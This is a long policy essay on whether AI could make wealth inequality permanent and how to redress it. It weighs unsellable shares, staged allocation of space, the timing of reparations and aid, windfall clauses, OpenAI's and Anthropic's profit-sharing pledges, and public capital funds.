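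For egalitarians, the answer depends on whether they compare people at one moment or over whole lives. A medical student is poorer than a surgeon today but may earn just as much over her life. On the whole-life view, if people lived for a million years, a thousand years of inequality would hardly matter, provided the positions later reversed or evened out. Permanent inequality could never even out, so on this view it is wrong mostly because it is permanent.

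Lasting inequality also matters to anyone who thinks people should have some chance of changing their position. LawAI's *Liberalism Forever* (2026) notes that Marx saw dangers in industrial capitalism, including falling wages and concentrated power, but wrongly expected them to end in crisis. Markets and democratic government led instead to higher wages, less inequality and more widely shared power. If liberal institutions could do that again, a very unequal start might be tolerable. But an underclass whose labour nobody needs would lack the bargaining power that industrial workers had, and would have to rely on its votes.

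### Unsellable shares and later rounds

The LessWrong critic suggests two ways to prevent a permanent underclass without taking anything from the rich.

One option is to forbid people to sell their share of space, borrow against it or lease it for a thousand years. The critic compares *AI 2040* to Russia's privatisation in the 1990s, when ordinary people received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply. Within a decade, control had passed to a few owners. The comparison is only partly fair, because Russians were selling during an economic collapse, whereas people in the scenario have a generous income. But they too would be selling something whose value they could not judge.

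One objection to a ban is that it blocks trades that both sides want. Someone who would much rather have a larger home near her friends than a galaxy she will never visit is worse off if she can't swap. The critic answers that the law already forbids people to sell their organs or sell themselves into slavery, and that almost everyone would find some use for their share. This answer is convincing for the part of a share that a person needs to stay alive, since selling it would be like selling years of her future, but it is less convincing for the rest. The law could, for example, ban people from selling their first galaxy but let them sell a second. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* mentions similar limits on sales for schemes that would give everyone company shares.

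A ban would keep equal shares equal, but it would itself be a form of lock-in. People born later would get nothing unless someone set resources aside for them.

The critic also suggests dividing only the nearest 1,000 light-years at first and letting later generations decide how to allocate each further shell of the same thickness. That first region contains something like ten million stars, far less than a trillionth of what people might eventually reach. Even if the rich received all of it, nearly everything would remain unallocated. By contrast, the supplement's own schedule would give away a tenth of the universe in the first round. Like the critic, Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends delaying decisions about space. It also recommends making new global institutions explicitly temporary.

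Delaying part of the allocation works only if the winners of one round can't rig the next. A commenter points out that people could clone themselves to collect more shares. The critic would count all of a person's clones as one claimant, and notes that later rounds could correct such mistakes, while a single permanent division could not. But someone would have to keep the unallocated galaxies out of private hands for thousands of years, and the early winners would have the motive and the money to prevent that.

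Staged allocation would answer the objections that depend on permanence. It wouldn't help people dominated by an owner today, or the heirs of people whose labour built another family's fortune. Unsellable equal shares would give the poor more security from the start, but they wouldn't repay a historical debt either, because the families who owe it would get the same share as everyone else.

The critic would be grateful for the world of *AI 2040*, which the post ranks among the best 5% of likely outcomes, but argues that this doesn't make its inequality acceptable and that calling it tolerable could do harm. Politicians may forget that it was called tolerable only on the condition that everyone is rich. The critic also says that people who expect their wealth to be frozen will take reckless risks to get more of it first, including fighting safety measures that delay their gains. The supplement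 similarly warns that if people expect bargaining power to decide who gets what, they will spend the crucial years competing for position instead of cooperating to reduce risk.

Whether to insist on fairer terms depends on how much doing so would reduce the chance of an agreement. Suppose the world has a 10% chance of reaching a deal like the one in *AI 2040*, every other outcome is a disaster worth nothing, and the unequal version of the deal is worth 90% as much as a fair one. Insisting on fairness would then be worthwhile only if it lowered the chance of a deal by less than one percentage point. A rule against selling galaxies might well meet that condition, since hardly anyone's fortune depends on buying them yet.

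## Whether injustice must be redressed before the transition

The case for redressing injustice before the transition rests on the premise that everyone's share of the world's wealth is about to stop changing. If so, corrections made now will last, and any remaining injustice may persist for as long as there are people. The economic reasoning, as Alexander summarises it in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, is that every fortune will grow at the same rate once AI does all the work and gives everyone equally good investment advice.

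Fixed shares of wealth alone aren't a reason to hurry, because owners can still give their shares away after the transition. Suppose a country owes its former colony €1 billion, and wealth of every kind grows 200-fold during the transition. If the country pays now and the colony invests the money, the colony ends up with €200 billion. If the country invests the €1 billion itself and hands over the proceeds afterwards, the colony ends up with the same amount and the same share of world wealth.

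The urgency argument therefore depends on an economic claim, that shares will soon stop changing by themselves, and a political claim, that people will then be less willing or able to change them on purpose.

### Duties of justice and the long run

*Longtermist Political Philosophy* (Schmidt and Barrett, 2023) discusses most of the moral ideas this argument needs, though it doesn't make the argument itself. It examines what longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time, implies for institutions.

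Schmidt and Barrett distinguish duties that one person owes to another from general duties to bring about something good. A thief who takes a woman's bicycle owes her a bicycle, even if her aunt buys her a new one. But people may also have a general duty to promote justice, whoever is to blame for the injustice. They imagine a button that would end injustices in a faraway country or prevent them in the far future, which anyone who could press presumably should.

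The general duty is the one that makes the long run so important. By one estimate, if humanity stays on Earth, the expected number of future people is 10,000 for every person alive today. If preventing more injustice matters more, most of the injustice worth preventing may lie in the future. This view, called "justice longtermism", has some strange implications. If all that matters is reducing injustice, human extinction would be a very effective way to do it. If justice adds up across people, a country could become more just by having more babies. The urgency argument can avoid both problems by assuming only that there will be future people and that it would be better if they did not inherit an unjust distribution.

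Schmidt and Barrett also argue that injustice is likely to last because people who benefit from unequal power tend to shape institutions to suit themselves, which blocks reform. Many former colonies, for example, still struggle with bad institutions that their colonisers set up. AI could also lock in a dictator's power or its own goals, and they write that it is crucial to have good institutions and values "when this lock-in occurs".

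That remark is about institutions and values, not shares of wealth, so it better supports changing who makes the rules than making a large one-off payment. They also see merit in patiently making institutions better at improving themselves, even if good results take a long time. Patience is the wrong policy only if the chance to reform is about to disappear.

Some philosophers, such as Michael Blake and Laura Valentini, hold that we have a duty to share wealth equally only with people who live under the same coercive institutions. On that view, Norway may have no duty to equalise its wealth with Burundi's, though a country would still have to compensate people it had wronged. A world government run by AI would put Norwegians and Burundians under the same institutions. The duty to share equally might then begin just when, according to the urgency argument, sharing will stop.

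### Whether equality now improves the distant future

The closest thing to evidence that reducing inequality has very long-term benefits is *Economic inequality and the long-term future* (Schmidt and Juijn, 2023). The paper examines whether slightly reducing income inequality within rich countries would raise total wellbeing over the next 50 years, the next 500 to 1,000 years, and the whole of the future.

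Their case for the next 50 years is strong. Each doubling of household income goes with a gain in life satisfaction of about 0.3 points on a ten-point scale. Raising one income from $10,000 to $20,000 therefore does about as much good as raising another from $80,000 to $160,000, at an eighth of the cost.

Whether equality slows growth matters a great deal over centuries. In an OECD study by Federico Cingano, a Gini coefficient one point lower (on a scale of 0 to 100) was associated with growth about 0.15 percentage points a year faster. Earlier studies disagree about whether inequality helps or harms growth. Cingano also found that growth suffers when the poorest 40% fall behind, but not when the very rich pull further ahead, and much of the inequality that Trammell and Patel predict comes from the very rich pulling further ahead.

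Schmidt and Juijn's case about the distant future rests mainly on existential risk, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. They argue that unequal countries tend to have weaker institutions, less trust and more polarised politics, and so may be worse at preventing wars and pandemics. In one study they cite, polarisation in the US House of Representatives correlated with income inequality at up to 0.95. They accept that causation might run the other way, or that something else might drive both, and they call their long-run argument somewhat speculative.

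None of this shows that redress can't wait until after the transition. Schmidt and Juijn also largely leave the gap between rich and poor countries to future research. They suggest that very unequal countries might find it harder to cooperate against global dangers. But a policy that narrows global inequality can widen inequality at home, as low-skilled migration sometimes does. They also think inequality may slow growth, partly by keeping poor families from investing in education, but that underinvestment would no longer slow growth once the economy stopped needing educated workers.

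### Whether later would be too late

Waiting is attractive because help gets cheaper relative to donors' wealth. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (Sahoo, Blumenstock et al., 2025) uses household surveys from 23 countries, home to half the world's poor, to estimate the cost of ending most extreme poverty through direct payments. Cutting the poverty rate in those countries from 12% to 1% would cost $170 billion a year. That is 5.5 times the amount by which the payments would reduce poor households' shortfall, because a real programme can't observe exactly who is poor and by how much. Ending most extreme poverty worldwide would cost about 0.3% of global GDP, or roughly $318 billion a year according to Stanford Graduate School of Business.

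If the world economy grew tenfold and the cost stayed the same, it would be 0.03% of GDP. At the 18% annual growth in Coefficient Giving's model, this would take about 14 years. Meanwhile, people would remain poor and some would die. That is reason enough to provide food and medicine now, whether or not today's inequalities would become permanent.

Correcting shares of wealth doesn't get cheaper in the same way. Giving the poorest half another 1% of the world's wealth costs everyone else 1% of it, whenever it happens, although people who had become 200 times richer might miss it less. The argument for correcting shares early therefore depends on whether the willingness or power to redistribute will shrink.

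Recent evidence about rich countries' willingness to give is discouraging. OECD (2026) figures show that aid from the main donor countries fell by 23.1% in real terms in 2025, the largest annual fall on record. It dropped from 0.34% of their national income to 0.26%, even though the same figures imply that their combined income rose. Rich countries evidently don't become more generous just because they can afford to. Private giving might make up some of the loss. *New AI Philanthropy Should Fund Country Health Partnerships, Not Just Interventions*, from the Center for Global Development, a think tank, projects that the AI boom will produce between $37 billion and $100 billion a year in philanthropy over the next few years. Aid fell by about $41 billion in 2025, so the low estimate would not quite cover the loss even if every dollar went to poor countries.

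A commenter on *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* is more optimistic about voters, since those who now oppose redistribution because they hope to get rich would lose that hope.

Redistribution could become harder even if more people wanted it. Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) argues that the worry about elites no longer needing workers also applies to badly governed countries, where that need has often improved institutions. It adds that AI surveillance could stop people from organising before they start. But Epoch AI points out that every developed country already makes large transfers to people whose labour it doesn't consider very valuable, above all the elderly. The state could extend such transfers to everyone.

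The example of pensions is reassuring for citizens but much less so for foreigners. Most voters have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves, but few have a similar personal stake in the welfare of Malawians. The political premise is therefore more plausible for inequality between countries than within them. But Malawians can't vote in rich countries' elections now either, and rich countries give them and everyone else in their position 0.26% of national income. The reason for doubting that rich countries will redress global injustice after the transition is therefore also a reason for doubting that they will do it before.

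#### Saving money for the transition

Philanthropists face a version of the same choice. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast episode from July 2026, MacAskill and Davidson argue that AGI is not a hard deadline for giving. A donor who invests now might have 10 to 100 times as much to give during the intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves AI. The donor could then hire AI systems to do work for which there are too few people today. They also discuss the danger that donors' values will change while they wait, which a donor could guard against by irrevocably giving the money to an independent foundation bound by a constitution. They think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

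*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (2026) replies that other donors' fortunes will grow too. A donor with $1 billion might provide half of this year's giving, but if she waits until it has grown to $10 billion, other donors may have a trillion dollars a year to spend. MacAskill's draft suggests that a large donor might spend 5% of her budget before the end of 2029. The reply recommends 30 to 50%, partly because people still have some power now and may not have it later.

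This point about other donors supports acting now on a cause that nobody will be able to help later, but it is a poor reason to hurry with redress. If a trillion dollars a year does arrive and goes to the poor, they won't depend on this year's billion. The danger for them is that the money will go to something else.

The best time for redress might be during the transition. Noema's *Here’s How To Share AI’s Future Wealth* warns that the political will for large-scale redistribution may not appear until labour markets collapse. At that point, many people would have lost their jobs but would still have their votes, and governments might still control the police and army. Relying on that moment would be dangerous, because it could be brief and nobody knows when it will come. Still, it may be worth preparing laws in advance so that a parliament could pass them quickly.

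Some donors feel a deadline for the opposite reason. In *Do short AI timelines demand short giving timelines?* (2025), a biologist reasons that if superintelligence goes horribly, he won't be around to help anyone in 2040, and if it goes wonderfully, nobody will need his help that badly, so either way he should give to global health now. *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending* models a similar idea, with an earlier arrival of AGI moving spending from slow projects to fast ones. This reasoning favours quick relief, whereas the lock-in argument favours assets that last, on the assumption that inequality will still matter in 2040 and long after.

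### What would last through the transition

A payment changes the recipients' later share of wealth only if it leaves them with something that lasts. Gómez-Carrera and colleagues estimate that in 2025 the poorest half of adults own 2% of personal wealth, or about €6,500 each. By that estimate, the average adult owns about €160,000, and the world's roughly 5.6 billion adults own about €900 trillion in total.

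The $318 billion a year that would nearly end extreme poverty is about 0.03% of this. If the recipients spend it all on food and rent, it will feed them and save some of their lives, but it won't change their later share. Even if they could save a whole year's payments, the poorest half's share would rise only from 2% to 2.03%. Raising it to 3% would take about €9 trillion in lasting assets, or €3,250 for each adult in the poorer half. The total is around sixty times what donor countries gave in aid in 2025.

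Cash does badly on this test because poor people need to spend it. If a family would invest a tenth of a gift in assets that keep up with the economy, a gift now would increase its later share more than a promise to pay afterwards only if the donor had less than a 10% chance of keeping the promise. A cow or a tin roof can change a family's life, but it doesn't count towards that tenth because its value won't grow 200-fold.

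Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, make the same distinction between income and ownership for whole economies. A state can equalise incomes by taxing capital and paying everyone a basic income, but the owners still hold the machines. They have reason to hide their capital and to lobby for payments that grow more slowly than their profits. If the economy grew at 18% a year and the payment stayed fixed, the payment's share of the economy would fall by four fifths within about ten years. A stake in the capital grows with the economy, but Growiec and colleagues warn that it reduces inequality only if people can't sell it.

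**Debt relief** should pass the test more easily than cash, because cancelling a debt is like handing the debtor an asset of the same value. How much it matters depends on interest rates. A government that owes €10 billion at a fixed 3% for thirty years will hardly notice the debt if its economy grows at 18%. But the model in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* has interest rates reaching 10–16% before the transition, which could ruin a government that has to borrow again every year or two. Even then, relief would change later shares only if the government spent the savings on something like power stations, not fuel subsidies.

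**Reparations** can take the form of cash, cancelled debts, land or company shares, and whether they pass or fail depends on which is used. They also have to be large, because compensation on the scale of today's aid budgets might settle a particular claim but would be very small compared with €900 trillion.

Faster AI adoption would raise incomes in poor countries, and Coefficient Giving values shortening their lag by one year at about $42.6 trillion. In the scenario it calls the plateau, that reduction would keep these countries' incomes about 17% higher for as long as the plateau lasted. But a country can use AI without owning it. In the model of Growiec and colleagues, inequality among a country's people is the same whether the profits go to foreigners or to AI systems acting for themselves. Adoption also doesn't guarantee growth. Rethink Priorities finds much better evidence that mobile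 money reduced poverty in East Africa than that it made whole economies more productive.

**Seats in AI governance** cost almost nothing compared with €9 trillion and might do more. New America's *Unlocking a Just AI Transition* proposes international bodies that could hear claims against AI companies and provide some redress. MacAskill's *Idea: the intelligence explosion convention* (2026) suggests that the United States should pause frontier development for a month and call a global convention once AI passes an agreed threshold. Small legal changes could matter too. Writing for Forethought, MacAskill suggests that new space laws could include a clause making any claim beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. He thinks such a clause might meet little resistance now, when hardly anyone expects to need it.

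A seat is valuable only if its holder can block decisions or trade its vote, and poor countries have little to bargain with. Forethought notes that Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan will have leverage because they supply essential parts of the chip industry. Some poor countries have minerals instead, but Rethink Priorities warns that mineral wealth often strengthens bad rulers. The Democratic Republic of the Congo dominates the world's cobalt supply and is still among the poorest countries. Its government could win a seat and a share of the proceeds while most Congolese remain unrepresented and receive none of the money.

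Enforceable votes and legal claims therefore look like the best value for someone who cares only about later shares. Large transfers of assets would be more certain to change those shares, but they would require trillions, and nobody is close to offering that much. Cash is still the best of these options for someone who is hungry now.

### Preventing catastrophe first

Redress lasts only if people keep control of the future. Growiec and colleagues say that if AI took over the economy, it would decide what people received, which might be nothing, and people's redistribution policies would become irrelevant. Many longtermists conclude that reducing this risk should come before redress.

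The poor also have a stake in reducing existential risk. Schmidt and Juijn report that estimates of a 10–20% chance of existential catastrophe this century are not uncommon. If the chance is 20%, cutting it to 19% raises everyone's expected later wealth by 1.25%. Transferring 1% of world wealth to the poorest half would raise their wealth by 50%, but it would cost €9 trillion. A transfer that raised it by 1.25% would cost about €225 billion. If cutting the risk by one percentage point cost less than that, it would be a better use of the money even for the poorest half, and everyone else would benefit too. This comparison assumes that each extra euro is equally valuable and that people could measure such a small change in risk, which they can't. Still, annual spending on AI safety is far below €225 billion, so some of it plausibly does more for the poor's distant prospects than the same sum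 in transfers would.

It does much less for them this year. The two aims also don't always compete. A treaty that gave more countries a say over advanced AI might reduce the risk of both an arms race and an unfair division afterwards. Schmidt and Barrett similarly argue that preventing pandemics serves both justice and the long term, because pandemics harm disadvantaged people most.

### Keeping the question open

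MacAskill's main alternative to settling everything before the transition is to settle less during it. In his essay for Forethought, he proposes that major new laws and institutions should expire, perhaps after 20 years, unless people renew them. He quotes Thomas Jefferson, who thought every constitution should lapse after 19 years. His modern example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones five years later and brought those into force four years after that. The United States found it easier to recruit other countries because they weren't committing permanently.

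This would suit disputes about historical injustice, in which people disagree about who owes what and would need a long time to work it out. But someone has to decide what happens when a law lapses. If a temporary division of space expired with nothing to replace it, whoever held the territory would probably keep it. An expiry date could also end redistribution. If a global tax on capital needed renewal every 20 years, its opponents could try to block it each time, and a single success might end the tax.

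MacAskill also wants to give institutions time to react by slowing the intelligence explosion and the industrial expansion that might follow it, for example through limits on new chips and power stations, or rules requiring people to supervise robots. Delay would also give some poor countries more time to catch up while their labour is still worth something. Another ten years at the pace of the past 25 would raise average consumption in India from an eighth of the American level to about a sixth without any transfers, which would do far more for Indians' later share than any aid budget.

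Delay harms people who would have lived longer or better with the new technology. It also would not help countries that aren't catching up. Ten more years like the recent ones would leave Sub-Saharan Africa with a smaller share than it has now.

### Debts that are already due

Some people would reject any discussion of timing on the grounds that a historical debt is due whether or not the transition comes. Schmidt and Barrett raise a similar objection to longtermism when they ask whether we should address present and past injustice before worrying about people who may never exist.

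For victims who are still alive, the risk of dying uncompensated is a stronger reason for haste than lock-in is. An eighty-year-old woman whom the state forced from her home as a child may not live until the transition, whatever happens to shares of wealth afterwards. Her grandchildren might inherit her claim, but nobody can compensate her once she has died.

It can also conflict with the test of what lasts. A donor can give people shares that they can't sell, on the grounds that these will do more for their descendants than cash would, but a debtor can't settle a debt that way. If the state owes the woman €50,000, it can't give her a certificate that she may not sell and tell her that it will be worth a fortune in 2060. The money is hers, and she may want to spend it on a hip operation.

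## Windfall clauses and other ways to share the gains

Some proposals for sharing the gains from AI would give people an income, and others would give them part of the capital. This difference matters more for lock-in than the size of the payment does, because whoever pays an income can usually stop, while people who own capital and vote on how to run it are harder to cut off. The best-known proposal, the windfall clause, would mostly provide income.

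### How a windfall clause works

A windfall clause is a commitment a company makes in advance to give away part of its profits if they become extraordinarily large. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed a binding contract that AI developers would sign voluntarily, long before anyone knew which of them would succeed. It measures pre-tax profits as a share of world output, so the thresholds for giving rise as the world gets richer. In its example, a company gives away a larger share of each further slice of profit, as with income tax brackets. The dollar amounts in the table assume world output of $110 trillion a year.

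| Slice of profits, as a share of world output | In dollars | Share of the slice the company gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $110 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $110 billion to $1.1 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.1 trillion to $11 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $11 trillion | 50% |

Suppose a company makes $5.5 trillion in profit in a year, equal to 5% of world output. It would owe nothing on the first $110 billion, $9.9 billion on the next $990 billion, and $880 billion on the remaining $4.4 trillion. The total, about $890 billion, is 16% of its profits and nearly three times the $318 billion a year that would end most extreme poverty. It would come to about $110 per person if shared equally worldwide.

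The company would keep more than $4.6 trillion before tax. If it spent this on more machines, it would own far more capital the following year, while people who spent their $110 would own no more than before. O'Keefe and colleagues also consider having the company pay in new non-voting shares, which would entitle recipients to part of its future profits. They acknowledge that the clause distributes the profits from advanced AI but leaves the technology under private control.

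Few companies would owe anything under a windfall clause today. In 2018, only the oil company Saudi Aramco had passed the lowest threshold, while Apple's profits were about 0.06% of world output. Apple has since passed that threshold too, earning about $133 billion before tax in its 2025 financial year. It would have owed about $230 million, less than 0.2% of its profits.

Anthropic is nowhere near the $110 billion threshold. In the third quarter of 2026, it had an operating loss of $567 million and a net loss of $23.3 billion, most of it from an accounting charge, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. Its revenue that quarter was $17 billion, so even with no costs it would have earned $68 billion a year at that rate.

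### Why a company might sign

A company might sign a windfall clause to please its customers and staff, or to make governments less likely to seize its profits. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than companies with a poor one. But investors might prefer a rival that had not signed one.

Signing a windfall clause costs a company little as long as a windfall is unlikely and far away. In one example from "The Windfall Clause", a company has a 1% chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060 onwards. Discounted at 10% a year, the expected cost at signing is about $650 million. By comparison, the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave $414 million, adjusted to the same year's dollars.

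By the same arithmetic, the promise becomes very expensive once success looks close. If the company had a 10% chance of owing that sum every year, starting in five years, signing would cost it about $290 billion. This is why O'Keefe and colleagues thought in 2020 that time was short. A company preparing to sell shares to the public on the strength of its future profits has much more to lose by signing now than it did then.

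### Whether it would have to pay

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors can give company money to charity if the gift is reasonable and could benefit the company. To judge what is reasonable, courts look at the federal tax deduction for corporate gifts, which is limited to 10% of taxable income. A windfall payment could be larger than that. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge a promise to make such payments by its expected cost on the day the directors made it. They compare the promise to the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was worth very little. The options eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax, but they were probably reasonable pay at the time.

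*The Windfall Clause* argues that the contract would bind the company, because American courts tend to enforce promises to charities. It also argues that a court would probably refuse a shareholder's request to block the payment, since blocking it would hurt people who had done nothing wrong. It proposes closing the obvious loopholes by counting the profits of subsidiaries and the proceeds of selling the AI. The small payments in the 1% bracket would also make the contract easier to enforce, because a company that had been paying for years would struggle to claim that it never meant to be bound.

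All this works only if courts can still make the company obey. A company that earned several percent of world output might be able to bribe or threaten judges, or get the law changed. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving the charities access to any AI that would help the company in court. But the company would have to hand over that AI just when it had decided to break its promise.

Even when a company wants to pay, the people entitled to the money may have no say. Union Minière du Haut-Katanga made huge profits mining uranium in the Belgian Congo for the first atomic bombs. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a large sum for social welfare. The governor declined because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

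O'Keefe and colleagues leave open who would decide how to spend a windfall. They suggest that people could elect some of the decision-makers, that international organisations could have a role, or that individuals could have the right to challenge decisions in court. Even a simple rule, such as an equal share for each country, would cause arguments. If the UN's 193 member states shared $890 billion equally, each would get $4.6 billion. That is about $3 for each person in India and more than $400,000 for each person in Tuvalu.

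### A model of when companies would join

In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) found that a clause could make the race to develop AI less dangerous, which is a further reason to sign. In their model, each company has a capability level and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety precautions slow a company down, so the company with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's *s* is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave everyone with nothing.

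A safe win is worth 1 to the winner. If a rival wins safely, the outcome is worth 1 − *e* to the loser, where *e* measures how much the companies dislike losing to each other. At *e* = 0, losing is as good as winning, and at *e* = 1 it is as bad as a disaster. If the companies know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, the leader chooses

$$s = \min\left(1, \frac{\Delta}{e}\right)$$

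Now suppose the companies agree that the winner will give away a fraction τ of the prize. Let *d* measure how bad they consider a donation, on the same scale as *e*. Because the winner keeps less, losing matters less, and the companies behave as if *e* had fallen to

$$e' = e\,\frac{1-\tau}{1-\tau d}$$

For example, if *e* is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, so there is a 60% chance of disaster. If the companies have pledged half the prize and *d* is 0.25, *e* falls to about 0.29 and the chance of disaster falls to 30%. Even though the leader gives away half its winnings, its expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.61, and the loser's rises from 0.20 to 0.44.

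Bova and colleagues find that the more dangerous the race is, the more companies gain from a clause. In a typical race between two companies, both would gain from pledging the entire prize if *d* was at most about 0.4. Even after learning who was ahead, companies would usually still prefer to have the clause.

But the result depends on how companies view giving away their profits. If a company's shareholders saw a donation as a total loss, *d* would be 1 and the formula would leave *e* unchanged. The clause would then cost money without making anyone safer. In the model, the clause also takes effect only if every competitor signs.

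A company with a very large lead can already be completely safe without losing the race, so it would be worse off signing a windfall clause. It is also the company most likely to dominate the economy. The model ends when somebody wins, so it can't show whether the winner would keep its promise.

### What AI companies have promised

No AI company appears to have signed a windfall clause. OpenAI came closest when it set up a profit-making subsidiary under its nonprofit in 2019. The subsidiary's first investors could earn up to a hundred times what they put in, and any further profits would go to the nonprofit, according to Vox's *How "windfall profits" from AI companies could fund a universal basic income*. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, found no other company in the AI supply chain that had to give away profits above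 a threshold.

OpenAI gave up this structure in 2025, when it became a public benefit corporation, a company that can balance its owners' returns against a public purpose. Its nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026).

Whether this is a better deal for the nonprofit depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Suppose the investors' caps had added up to $1 trillion. If OpenAI's lifetime profits were $500 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the cap but would get $130 billion from a 26% stake. If the profits were $10 trillion, it would have received $9 trillion under the cap but would get only $2.6 trillion from the stake. The new arrangement therefore gives the nonprofit more in ordinary circumstances but much less in the case of a windfall. Dennis and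 colleagues cite reports that OpenAI wanted to drop the old model to become more attractive to investors. This suggests that companies may abandon a promise to share a windfall once the windfall looks likely.

The OpenAI Foundation is extremely rich but has given away very little. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the foundation made about $41 million in grants in 2025, or about $1 for every $4,000 it held at the end of the year. It has pledged $25 billion for health and for protecting society against the risks of AI, and plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026. The foundation also controls OpenAI, but the public doesn't elect the foundation's board.

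Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it would put 5% of its shares into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund if its stockholders approve. Those shares would be worth about $50 billion if the company is worth close to $1 trillion. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reports that Anthropic is devoting about 20% of its shares to the public good when its other commitments are included, and more if its value passes certain milestones. Those milestones make the pledge somewhat like a windfall clause paid in shares. But the fund would be part of the company, and Anthropic has not yet said who would run it or whom it would help.

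If the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's fund gave everything they held to the poorest half of the world's adults, each person would get less than $80. Their stakes could become far more valuable as the companies grow, but the poor would own none of that wealth unless the two organisations gave them the shares themselves.

### Predistribution

In *Predistribution over Redistribution*, an article for the Collective Intelligence Project, Saffron Huang and Sam Manning object that a windfall clause pays out too late. The payments become large only after one company earns more than 1% of world output. By then, the company might be powerful enough to overturn its promise or ignore it.

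Huang and Manning also doubt that governments would let a company get that far. The Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, had revenue that peaked at about 0.4% of world output in the 1970s, and the government later broke the company up. The British state eventually took over the East India Company, which had its own armies and ruled much of India.

These two objections apply in different circumstances. If governments can still break up an AI company, they can probably enforce its promises too. If they can't, the clause may be worthless, but so may most laws. Where governments can enforce it, a clause could still be useful because it can pay people anywhere, whereas a national tax mostly benefits citizens of the country that collects it.

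The article also understates a company's payment under the clause by a factor of ten. It says that a company with profits equal to 10% of world output would donate about 1.81% of those profits. The payment would be 1.81% of world output, which is about 18% of the profits. The company would still keep more than four fifths of its profits.

Huang and Manning favour predistribution, which means spreading assets and bargaining power before income is earned rather than taxing and transferring it afterwards. They suggest helping more people own shares in AI companies, pooling computing power between countries, training local developers, building internet connections, and making sure new models work in more languages.

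Some of these ideas would do much more than others to prevent lock-in. Shares would give people capital, and so would computing power if they owned the chips. A model that works in Hausa is more useful to a Nigerian shopkeeper, but she still has to rent it from the company that made it. Training helps only while people can sell their skills, and full automation would make most skills worth little. A programmer who earned good wages for ten years and bought shares with them would be better protected than one who had only her training.

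### Who controls the capital

In an article for Epoch AI, Trammell and his colleague Anson Ho compare ways of giving everyone an income after AGI by how much control each would give people over the capital that produces the income. Their scale runs from philanthropy, which gives people no control, to machines that each citizen could switch off. The last column of the table adds what could end each benefit.

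| Scheme | What people get | Who controls the capital | What could end the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts | Private owners | Donors stop giving |
| Universal basic income | Cash from the state | Private owners, within the law | The government stops paying |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends from capital the state owns | The state, as a shareholder | The government keeps the dividends |
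| Universal basic capital | Their own shares | Citizens, as shareholders | People sell their shares, or the state seizes them |
| Basic capital with kill switches | Machines they can shut down or even destroy | Citizens, directly | Someone disables the switches or takes the machines |

A sovereign wealth fund has an advantage over a tax on mobile capital, because the fund still receives dividends from its shares if a company moves abroad. A large fund may also invest more cheaply than millions of small savers and buy into private companies that they can't. But a fund gives ordinary people power only while they control the government, since a dictator who took over the state would also control its shares.

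Basic capital spreads this risk, since anyone seizing the shares would have to take them from millions of owners. People could also buy shares with a basic income, so it isn't obvious that the state should buy them on their behalf. Epoch AI's article gives three reasons why it might be right to do so. People used to living on wages may save too little, the state may be able to arrange ownership more cheaply than millions of individuals could, and concentrated ownership may harm everyone, including those who sold. Someone who sells her shares to a billionaire gets the full price but bears only a tiny part of the resulting loss of democratic control, so she may sell even if everyone would be better off if nobody did.

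Kill switches would let people withdraw their machines as striking workers withdraw their labour. They would be much safer than the power to release a virus, because each person could stop only her own equipment. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea may sound cartoonish and that doing it badly would create immense risks. The switches would also fail against a ruler whose army and power stations lacked them.

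#### The American proposals

American politicians and executives are already debating milder ways to share the gains. Chivers (2026) reports in *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake* that Dario Amodei has proposed a universal basic income funded by taxes on AI companies. This would give people an income without changing who owns the companies.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and his colleagues have suggested that the leading American AI companies each put 5% of their shares into a public fund. *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026) reports that the idea is modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil wealth. OpenAI's contribution would be worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each American. If the fund paid out 5% a year, each person would get about $6 a year from that contribution. A 5% stake would also give the government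 very little say in how the companies were run.

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would use a one-time tax to put 50% of the stock of the largest AI companies into a public fund, according to Android Authority's *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*. The fund would be worth an estimated $7 trillion and would initially pay every American about $1,000 a year. The president would pick a seven-person commission from a list provided by Congress, and the commission could block company decisions that it thought would harm the public.

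This would do more than the other two proposals to change who holds power, but much of that power would go to the seven commissioners. Whether it ended up with the public would depend on elections and on the Senate, which would have to confirm the commissioners.

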